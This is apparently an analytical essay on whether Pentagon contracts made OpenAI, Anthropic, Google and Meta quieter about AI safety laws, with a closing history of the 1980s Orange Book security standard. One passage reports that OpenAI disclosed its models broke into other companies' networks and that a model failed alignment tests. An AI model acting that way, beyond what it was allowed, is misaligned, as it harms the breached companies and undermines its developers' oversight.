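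Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. Building on this scale requires chips, electricity and permits. States, local governments and utilities control much of this, but the federal government sets chip tariffs and export rules and can speed up or delay some permits. A company with commitments this large can lose more from an unfriendly administration than it could earn from a $200 million agreement.

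This makes the muting prediction hard to test. Meta has no Pentagon agreement for its models, but it needs chips, power and permits as much as its rivals do. If all these companies become quieter about safety laws, the cause may be their general dependence on the government rather than their defense contracts. A fair test has to compare companies that need the same favors from the government but differ in their military sales.

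### Which side can replace the other

Revenue share measures only part of a company's dependence on a customer. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that one party depends on another more when it wants what the other provides more and has fewer other places to get it. A customer who buys 10 percent of a company's output has little power over the company if other buyers are waiting, while the only supplier of a cheap part can have a great deal of power over the companies that need it.

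By this standard, the Pentagon had little leverage over Anthropic as a customer. The company's annualized revenue rose by about $5 billion in the few weeks before the designation, more than 30 times the Pentagon business it was about to lose. The Pentagon was at first the more dependent of the two. Insiders told Axios in March that Claude was far better for warfare than its rivals, which might need months to come close. But by mid-June, Fortune reports, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models.

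Anthropic can find another customer, but nobody can replace the government in its other roles, such as those of the Commerce Department. Emerson's theory therefore predicts that AI companies will be careful with the administration, and that winning or losing a Pentagon contract will make only a modest difference.

Research on other industries suggests that government money can influence what organizations say. Gerald Salancik (1979), in *Interorganizational Dependence and Responsiveness to Affirmative Action*, examined how large American defense contractors answered an inquiry about their treatment of women. Companies that relied more on government sales tended to show more concern for affirmative action, which the government was then promoting. This supports the idea that contractors adapt to their customer's politics, though answering a letter takes little effort and the answer may not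 reflect how a company actually hires.

A closer parallel to muting comes from newspapers. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli (2011) compared how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to government corruption between 1998 and 2007 with how much the government spent on advertising in each paper. When monthly advertising was one standard deviation higher, coverage of the scandals was lower by about a quarter of a front page per month, or 18 percent of a standard deviation. The effect is noticeable but moderate, and part of it may arise because governments reward papers that already treat them kindly. The comparison is also limited because criticizing the government is a newspaper's job, whereas an AI company can stay out of a debate on legislation without anyone noticing.

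The Anthropic case offers a little direct evidence of caution. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, several trade associations for government contractors told it that their members feared similar treatment "without any prior 'findings or process'". Complaining through an association exposes a company less than complaining under its own name. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Both groups were trying to help Anthropic win, so their predictions of silence are not neutral, and both did speak out themselves.

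Amodei softened his tone too. In early March he apologized for a leaked memo attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI, saying he had written it hastily and that it did not reflect his considered views. Anthropic sued the government the next working day. Financial pressure may have made him more polite, but the company still did not accept the clause.

Anthropic's ownership may have made this easier. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters after the share sale, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Ordinary shareholders who want the company to settle its dispute with the Pentagon therefore can't simply vote out the managers. The company must also weigh a public purpose, the responsible development of AI, against its shareholders' profits. A more conventional company might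 have given in to the same pressure.

### A war that cut off Taiwan's chips

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war between the United States and China could interrupt the supply that all these companies' plans depend on. A shortage alone might stop Anthropic's growth without reducing its revenue. Chips already installed in data centers would keep working for years, and if no new ones arrived, computing capacity would be scarce and an AI company could probably charge more for what it had.

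Commercial revenue would fall by half only if something else happened as well. Many of the companies that pay for AI would be in trouble themselves, since they also need Taiwanese chips and trade with China. Cyberattacks could disrupt data centers. Or the government could take part of the computing capacity. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Military work would then replace commercial sales, and a company could become dependent on the Pentagon without choosing to.

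Costs would be a problem even if revenue did not fall. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and mainly blamed computing power bought at high prices under short-term commitments. Wartime scarcity would presumably drive those prices much higher. Some of the $895.4 billion in commitments would lapse if suppliers could not deliver, but a company could still owe large fixed payments for buildings and power while it waited for chips. Its reserves would give it time, but part of them is a credit line that may be harder to use in a financial crisis.

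In a war over Taiwan, the government would control the scarce chips and might be one of the few customers still increasing its spending. The Pentagon could supply much less than 10 percent of a company's revenue and still decide whether it got the computing power to train its next model. Present revenue figures are therefore a poor guide to wartime dependence. In 2026 Anthropic could withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer because it had so many others and could still buy chips, but a war would threaten both.

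## What the companies did about safety laws before and after their military contracts

If military business makes AI companies quieter about safety rules, the change should show in how they responded to particular bills. Several of the main fights over AI safety law took place before the Pentagon agreements of summer 2025, and others came after, so each company can be compared with its own earlier record. Meta, which made no Pentagon agreement for its models, serves as a rough control.

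| Company | Measure | Date | Position | Military business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 (California) | Summer 2024 | Opposed | Cybersecurity work with DARPA |
| Google | SB 1047 | Summer 2024 | Opposed | Share of a Pentagon cloud contract |
| Meta | SB 1047 | Summer 2024 | Opposed | None for Llama, whose terms prohibited it |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | August 2024 | Cautious support | Policy exceptions for a few agencies |
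| OpenAI | Federal bar on state AI laws | March 2025 | Asked for one | Partnership with Anduril |
| Anthropic | Federal bar on state AI laws | May and June 2025 | Lobbied against it | Claude sold through Palantir |
| OpenAI | SB 53 (California) | August 2025 | Wanted other agreements to count as compliance; later endorsed the law | Pentagon prototype agreement |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | September 2025 | Endorsed | Pentagon prototype agreement |
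| OpenAI and Anthropic | RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Welcomed the final version | Pentagon prototype agreements |
| OpenAI | SB 3444 (Illinois) | April 2026 | Supported limits on liability | Classified agreement |
| Anthropic | SB 315 (Illinois) | Spring 2026 | Negotiated amendments | Excluded by the Pentagon |
| OpenAI | SB 315 | July 2026 | Supported, including its audits | Classified agreement |
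| All four | White House accord | September 2026 | Signed | Classified agreements at OpenAI and Google, none at Meta, Anthropic excluded |

### Before the Pentagon agreements

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and it would have let the state sue a developer whose failure led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in the summer of 2024, when none of them had an agreement to supply AI models to the Pentagon. Such agreements therefore can't have caused their opposition, and cost and legal exposure are enough to explain it.

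Anthropic helped to change the bill, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports, and then gave it hesitant approval. On August 21 Dario Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". Newsom vetoed it the following month.

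Elon Musk also backed SB 1047, a bill that most of the industry disliked, even though his rocket company, SpaceX, already earned a lot from military contracts. xAI was a separate company then, and stricter rules for its bigger rivals may have suited him.

The next dispute was over who should regulate AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation" and "undermining America's leadership position", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). This was three months before OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. It already had a partnership with Anduril and presumably hoped for more military work, but it had opposed SB 1047 before that partnership existed.

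House Republicans then put a ten-year bar on state AI regulation into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Anthropic, which was already selling Claude to defense agencies through Palantir, privately lobbied Congress against the bar, and in June Amodei publicly called it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate removed the bar on July 1. Anthropic's opposition evidently did not stop the Pentagon from giving the company its agreement on July 14.

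### Two contractors and one California bill

California's second attempt, SB 53, became the best available test of the muting prediction. According to KQED, the largest AI developers would have to make public how they handle safety and security, and tell the state about any critical incident within 15 days. The bill would also protect employees who report dangerous behavior.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom about the state's plans on August 11, 2025, eight weeks after the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, eight weeks after its own award was announced. The two companies took different positions despite having nearly identical agreements with the same ceiling, so the contracts don't explain the difference.

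KQED notes that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. It had a new military contract to protect, and its preference for federal regulation of frontier AI gave it an easy reason to stay out of the debate. It endorsed the bill anyway, arguing that advances in AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". The endorsement makes it very unlikely that Anthropic was learning to keep quiet for its military customer.

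Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was firmer than Amodei's letter on SB 1047 the year before, but SB 53 was a milder bill. Earlier that month, lawmakers had removed a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had fought in earlier bills, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. The firmer support may reflect the milder bill rather than a change in Anthropic's views. The endorsement shows that Anthropic was still willing to support a safety law, but not that it would have supported one as strict as SB 1047.

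OpenAI's letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), came from the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. He proposed to Newsom that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or had "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". He did not ask Newsom to abandon regulation. The agency he meant was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, and he did not mention the Pentagon.

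He did make a national security argument. He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to, and he asked Newsom to imagine California burdening its aerospace companies with inconsistent rules during the Space Race. OpenAI had made much the same argument in March, before it became a defense contractor, though it is also what one would expect a contractor to say.

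The proposal suggests that, contrary to the muting prediction, a company with good relations in Washington may speak up more about safety law, to get its federal agreements accepted in place of state rules. Accepting the agreements has some merit, since federal testers can see classified information and a state agency usually can't. But a negotiated agreement is easier to change than a law, and the company can decline to renew it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI ultimately endorsed the California law.

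Anthropic also warmed to New York's RAISE Act after becoming a Pentagon contractor, though here too the text had moved closer to the company's position. In June 2025, a month before Anthropic got its Pentagon agreement, its cofounder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. When she signed it in December, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and repeated their calls for a federal law.

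### Illinois in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic differed much more than before. OpenAI had its classified agreement and more to lose, while the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. Under the muting prediction, OpenAI should by then have been more reluctant than Anthropic to support safety laws.

In Illinois, OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected an AI developer from liability for a catastrophe unless it caused the incident "intentionally or recklessly". The developer would have needed a public safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing one, Fortune (2026) reports. Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass. Caitlin Niedermeyer, an OpenAI official, testified for it and warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land. OpenAI had made the same argument before it had any Pentagon agreement, and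 a company can want to limit lawsuits whether or not it does military work.

Three months later, OpenAI supported a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year. The state House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It was the first state law to require such audits. In an article for the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, OpenAI called the audits the law's most significant advance.

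OpenAI opposed a state safety law when it had no large defense contract. Two years later, and four months after it began classified military work, it was endorsing compulsory audits. For several reasons, these dates do not show that military business makes companies more favorable to regulation.

Auditors under the Illinois law check whether a company is following the framework it wrote for itself, but don't judge whether its safeguards are adequate, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out. A company with a vague framework may therefore pass easily. The audits and the duty to publish a framework don't begin until January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

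OpenAI also had a strategy for using state laws to its advantage. Lehane told Politico that, with Congress deadlocked, the company wanted big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers were pursuing such a standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. For a company that can't prevent state regulation, the next best outcome is for every state to adopt the same rules, especially if the company helped to write them.

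A week after Pritzker signed the law, Lehane (2026) set out the limits of this support in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He backed published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, but warned states against "policy creep" beyond them. He wrote that states should not manage major national security risks, because federal experts have classified access and can work closely with the companies. He also wanted Congress to strengthen CAISI and put the federal government, which is also OpenAI's military customer, in charge of testing the most advanced systems.

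Supporting audits had also become politically safer, because some Republicans in Congress now backed them. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had called for a "minimally burdensome" federal framework, but a bipartisan draft bill in the House now included mandatory third-party audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to EY (2026).

Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others negotiated amendments to the Illinois law that delayed the start of some duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the law creates no civil liability, according to Tech Jack Solutions. It isn't clear which party asked for which change. Anthropic had already lost its Pentagon business by then, so if it did want a softer bill, that was probably because it would have to comply with it.

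### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Companies and their executives can also influence safety law by paying to elect or defeat the people who write it. Two networks of political committees did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and supports light federal rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors behind Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

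Meta set up two committees of its own in August and September 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry, one in California and the other in state elections elsewhere. Meta had no Pentagon agreement to protect, so its spending is a good reason not to assume that the Pentagon awards led to Leading the Future, which appeared a month after them.

Anthropic's gifts are the most useful for testing the muting prediction, because their dates are known and they came both before and after the company's exclusion. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the organization that heads the Public First network. Anthropic was then a Pentagon contractor in a tense negotiation about its red lines. The gift was ten times what the Pentagon had legally committed to Anthropic at signing.

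On July 21, nearly five months after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money in May to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it for or against candidates. So Anthropic and its chief executive kept pushing for AI safety laws both while the company had its military contract and after losing it.

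Anthropic says both of its gifts to Public First Action may be used only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. This condition has limited effect, because money given for one purpose frees other donations for another. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that a week after the February gift, the organization's Democratic arm put $450,000 behind a congressional candidate. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that by the end of June the organization said it had raised more than $80 million, so most of its money came from donors other than Anthropic. One of its founders is Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel who criticized the surveillance clauses in OpenAI's contract. His organization takes money from OpenAI's competitor, though that doesn't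 determine whether his legal arguments are correct.

The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary for a seat in Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total for the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not much of a defeat for safety regulation.

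Donations by Brockman, OpenAI's president, make it harder to say what the company's position is. In a July blog post, Lehane listed New York's law among the achievements that other states should copy. Weeks earlier, a network partly funded by Brockman had spent millions trying to keep one of the law's authors out of Congress. Brockman gave in his own name, and executives are entitled to disagree with their employers. But legislators considering a stricter bill may pay more attention to the network's attack advertisements than to Lehane's post.

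Candidates backed by the AI industry did badly in the November elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the losing Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Citing a tally of the closest races, Stan reports that most Republicans funded by either AI network lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency committees together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. White's totals reflect crypto's results more than AI's, because crypto spent more.

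Public anger at AI gives the companies a reason, unrelated to their military work, to sound more favorable to regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how opposition to data centers helped shape key races in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and observers told him the committees had noticed how much the public disliked the technology. Even before the vote, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

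### Was Anthropic punished for its policy views?

Amodei told his staff that the government turned on Anthropic partly because the company supported regulation. If he was right, the case would strongly support the muting prediction, because any other supplier could see that campaigning for a safety law can turn the government against a company.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that officials resented Anthropic's politics well before the contract dispute. Administration officials complained that the company had hired several people from the Biden administration. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into passing rules that would hurt its competitors. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials close to Sacks had looked into whether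 Claude was a "woke AI". Trump's ban came fifteen days after the first gift to Public First Action, and he attacked the company's politics when he announced it.

However, the Pentagon does not seem to have made its contracts depend on the companies' positions on safety laws. Anthropic got its Pentagon agreement two weeks after the Senate removed the bar on state AI laws that Anthropic had lobbied against. It then endorsed SB 53 without losing the agreement, and the Pentagon was still exchanging draft clauses with it after the $20 million gift. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the all-lawful-uses clause and did not mention its positions on legislation. OpenAI later signed the clause, supported compulsory audits in Illinois, and kept its classified work.

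The court rulings don't settle the question. The retaliation that Judge Lin found was mainly for speech about the contract dispute, and the appeals court attributed the exclusion to the refused clause.

Most likely, the refusal triggered the punishment and years of political irritation made it harsher. A supplier with more friends in the administration might have lost its contract without also being barred, for a few weeks, from doing business with any military contractor. If so, a company can support safety laws and keep its military work, but doing so is risky because it will have fewer defenders if it ever has a dispute with the Pentagon over something else.

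Amodei became more diplomatic while Anthropic was under contract. In October 2025, he answered the administration's criticism with a statement that stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance on some points, and in December he met officials and senators to improve relations. But Anthropic did not change its positions on the bills.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised that each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised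 to. Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

Military business doesn't predict which companies signed the accord. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Meta sells the Pentagon no models under the 2025 or 2026 agreements. Anthropic signed although the Pentagon had excluded it. Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell cloud services to the military, attended the White House lunch but did not sign. Five weeks before an election, nearly every large AI company had reasons to want a voluntary accord with the president's name on it.

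It could also be a way to head off legislation. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", but only "over time", and on the same day Trump said he would never "stifle" the technology. Amodei was the least celebratory of the signers, telling reporters that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability and regulation would reduce the dangers. On this evidence, Anthropic still supported binding rules, though by signing it gave some credibility to a promise of self-policing.

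The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies accepted the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

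If the companies keep these promises, their safety staff will gain a route to the board, which the Pentagon contracts did not visibly give them. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe could tell the auditor, and directors would have to read the auditor's report. That would give safety staff real influence, but the promises came from the public's fears about AI, not from a military buyer's demand for reliable systems.

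Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, is one of the vice chairs of the task force that oversees the accord. He also has a large say in which companies supply AI to the military, so a company that reported an awkward safety problem to the task force would be telling its customer. Michael could use the position to demand better testing, since he has an interest in models that work. But a cautious supplier might well tell him less than it would tell an independent regulator.

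### The companies' own promises and delays

Companies' voluntary actions are a useful check on what they tell legislators. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that matches safeguards to a model's dangers. The company dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, reasoning that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

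There is no good evidence that the Pentagon influenced the revision, though it came in the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum. The Pentagon wanted freedom to *use* Claude as it liked, and the scaling policy mainly governs when Anthropic may train and release models. The change also doesn't fit a general retreat under pressure, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause days later. Competition with other AI companies, the reason Anthropic gave, is a better explanation. Competition is also an argument for regulation, because a law would bind every company at once, and Anthropic gave its first $20 million to promote such laws that month. A sceptic could fairly answer that Anthropic was weakening the promise it controlled while paying to promote laws that might never pass.

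On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said Astra had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The next day, Altman said OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

Safety testing clearly stopped a product at a military contractor in this case. The halt would support the leverage prediction if the Pentagon had demanded the tests, or if OpenAI had feared losing military work by releasing a model that exceeded its instructions. Nobody has reported either. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models broke into other companies' networks, and it announced the halt on the eve of the White House meeting. Both events would have put pressure on OpenAI even without a defense contract. The halt is evidence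 against a broader version of the muting prediction, in which military business makes a company careless about safety in general.

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares had begun trading eleven days earlier. A new public company usually tries not to surprise its investors, so the timing shows that the listing had not made Anthropic noticeably more timid. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

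OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the same autumn, although OpenAI had military work and the Pentagon had by then stopped using Anthropic's products. Having no military deadlines may have left Anthropic free to be careful, but that would not explain why OpenAI had halted a finished model two months earlier, arguably a more expensive decision.

### How much four companies can prove

The prediction that military work mutes support for safety laws can be tested directly only on companies that supported such laws before they had military business. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047. Only Anthropic backed that bill and then faced a comparable one as a Pentagon contractor, and the prediction was wrong in that one case.

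Anthropic's case is enough to refute the claim that a defense contract always silences a company, but it can't show that contracts have no effect on average. Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalize from, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, its controlling trust has no financial stake, and its brand depends on caution. A contract might silence a more typical company with only a mild interest in regulation. Anthropic's own contract might also have led it to ask for less than it otherwise would have, which its public positions wouldn't reveal.

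Google has taken a less visible part in the state debates than OpenAI or Anthropic, as it might if military work had muted it. But it had opposed SB 1047 before its classified agreement, and Demis Hassabis published ideas on how to govern AI in July 2026, less than three months after Google signed the agreement. Its low profile could as easily reflect its antitrust cases or a preference for letting trade associations argue for it.

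Differences between the bills make it hard to compare the companies' positions before and after their military contracts. Each later state law was milder than SB 1047 in important respects, so a company's growing support may only mean that legislators had learned what the industry would accept. Over the same two years, the administration changed, public opinion turned against AI, and the companies became far richer. Any of these changes could affect a company's position as much as a Pentagon contract could, and they all happened to every company at about the same time.

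Commercial interest explains the most about the companies' behavior with the fewest assumptions. It explains why three companies opposed liability before they had military agreements, why OpenAI came to support uniform state laws once it could not stop them, and why Meta spent heavily on elections without a military agreement. It explains Anthropic's $40 million less well, unless, as Sacks believed, the company expects regulation to hurt its rivals more than itself.

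A harder test may come in 2027, when Democrats control Congress and could pass binding federal rules that Trump does not want. OpenAI and Google would then have classified work to protect, Meta would have much less, and Anthropic would have little left to lose at the Pentagon. If OpenAI and Google went silent on a bill no stricter than the Illinois law that OpenAI praised in July, while Meta's position did not change, that would be the first good evidence that military contracts keep companies quiet about safety laws.

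## An earlier test: Pentagon standards for secure computers

In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to get American computer manufacturers to build more secure products by publishing a standard and encouraging its offices to buy products that met it. The leverage prediction depends on a military buyer being able to strengthen a supplier's specialists in this way. Computer security engineers were then in much the same position as safety staff at AI companies are now. They worried about rare but serious failures, and few ordinary customers asked for their work.

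### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, many people could use one computer at the same time, and the military wanted users with different security clearances to share a machine. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, used the same aircraft and crews for ordinary cargo and sometimes for secret missions, and it wanted to handle both kinds of flight on a computer that people without clearances could also use. A Pentagon task force reported in 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely.

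Steven Lipner describes what followed in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). He worked on the Air Force's problem in the early 1970s and later managed development of a secure system at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The military first paid researchers and contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, promoted a different strategy, in which the government would publish criteria and test commercial products against them. Manufacturers disliked this less than building to government specifications.

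The Pentagon published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. In a revised edition, the Department of Defense (1985) gave it three purposes: to help users judge how far to trust a system, to tell manufacturers what to build into their commercial products, and to help officials write security requirements into purchases. The table lists the Orange Book's classes from weakest to strongest, with the examples officials had in mind in 1982.

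| Class | Main demand | Expected example |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail to reach a higher class | Unevaluated products |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict access to their files | Unix |
| C2 | Also traces actions to individuals, logs them, and clears leftover data | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Also labels data by sensitivity and enforces access rules that users cannot override | A modified Honeywell mainframe system |
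| B2 | Also needs a formal model of the security rules and a search for hidden leaks | Multics, a time-sharing system |
| B3 | Also needs a security core small enough to analyze and test | A planned redesign of Multics |
| A1 | Same features as B3, with mathematical methods applied to the design | SCOMP, a small Honeywell system |

The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In division C, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upward, the system imposes mandatory controls on access, so a program that handles Top Secret data cannot copy it into a file that someone with only a Secret clearance can read, even if the user wants it to. The Orange Book's architects considered these controls the right way to secure computers. They called B1 "training wheels" and expected manufacturers to move quickly to B2 and above.

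A new center inside the National Security Agency evaluated the products. The manufacturer had to supply source code, complete design documents, a working system, and employees who could answer questions. The evaluators told the manufacturer about weaknesses during the evaluation so it could fix them, then published a report with a rating. Even if a product earned a good rating, officials still had to approve each installation before an office could put secrets on the machine.

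### What security staff gained

Most manufacturers that wanted a rating employed a person or a small team to handle product security and evaluation. Some of these people had commented on drafts of the Orange Book, and many spoke at the government's yearly security conferences. So the Pentagon standard had given them jobs and a professional community, and had given their employers a reason to listen to them.

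It could also expose a real defect. Officials had named RACF, IBM's security add-on, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it got only C1. According to Lipner, people at the time thought this was because RACF did not ensure that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, but a competing product, ACF2, included it and earned C2. Security engineers at IBM could now point to a rival that offered the protection their colleagues considered too slow.

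Much of the other work was less useful. Evaluators and manufacturers argued for years about what the criteria meant, posting more than 2,500 entries in an online forum. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand extensive design documents even for C2, which had modest written requirements. Manufacturers hired people to write these documents to satisfy evaluators, but the engineers building the product did not use them as a guide. Lipner tells this mostly from the manufacturers' side, and the evaluators had a fair point that they could not judge a system they did not understand. Still, a manufacturer could enlarge its security team to meet the standard without giving the team any influence over the design.

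Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, shows that a standard could produce better results. Its developer, the System Development Corporation, had seen earlier projects go wrong because mathematicians wrote the formal specification while programmers wrote the code separately. For Blacker, the company had the mathematicians check the design documents and later the code, and they found problems early. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. But it was a government program with a committed customer, which a manufacturer selling on the open market did not have.

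### DEC's secure VAX

DEC tried to reach A1 with a commercial product for the VAX, its successful line of minicomputers. The product would divide one VAX into several virtual computers, so that Secret and Top Secret work could share the hardware without mixing. DEC conceived the project in 1981, had a research prototype running by 1984, and began full trials at customers' sites in late 1989. The engineers considered the trials highly successful and were confident that the system could earn A1, although they never completed the formal specification.

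Lipner, the manager responsible, canceled it in 1990. He judged that there were too few buyers and that canceling was a better business decision than "living with an unprofitable offering". Some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers. Years later he told an audience that "nobody wanted a system that secure", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

By then, the VAX model the system ran on was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The system was also designed for many people sharing one computer, while customers were moving to individual workstations. DEC had plans to address these problems but doubted that sales would ever cover the cost.

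The government also made the market smaller. The State Department put strict export controls on operating systems in classes B3 and A1, which would probably have interfered with sales even to NATO allies. The controls had a serious purpose, since secure computers would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to spy on adversaries. But they limited where manufacturers could sell products that another part of the government was asking them to invest in.

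Honeywell had a similar experience, selling fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never breaking even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that aiming for A1 instead of B3 would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent, so the company dropped further formal work. Government buyers had often asked for strong security in their requests for bids and then waived or weakened the requirement. Each buyer may have had good reason to prefer a cheaper, more modern machine, but together these decisions kept sales of secure systems low and prices high, which gave later buyers the same reason to choose other machines.

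The security specialists' main problem at DEC was a lack of customers, not a lack of authority. Lipner, who had reviewed the Orange Book before its publication, ran the project and could decide whether to ship the product. The standard had helped people like him get years of funding, but it could not create demand for the product.

### "C2 by '92"

By the end of 1990, the center had completed only 20 evaluations, including some of new versions of the same product. Only three products had reached B2 or above. Meanwhile, the government had lowered its target. *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring shared systems up to C2 if the systems held classified or sensitive information and their users had different access rights. Officials called the goal "C2 by '92".

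The policy allowed exceptions where compliance would cost too much, be technically unsound, or delay operations. An agency had to justify each exception in writing and work toward removing the need for it. The Naval Information Systems Management Center's *Controlled Access Protection (CAP) Guidebook* (1992), for example, allowed temporary waivers for compelling cost or technical reasons and limited each request to three pages. It came out in August, a month after the policy's five-year deadline, although the Navy's own deadline was the end of the year.

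Officials could request indefinite waivers of some security features for ordinary personal computers, as long as users still had to identify themselves. This was practical because PCs then had little built-in security. But computing was moving to PCs, so the Navy was most lenient about the machines whose makers most needed pressure to improve security. For systems with less sensitive data, officials could confirm compliance by reviewing documents, without testing the systems.

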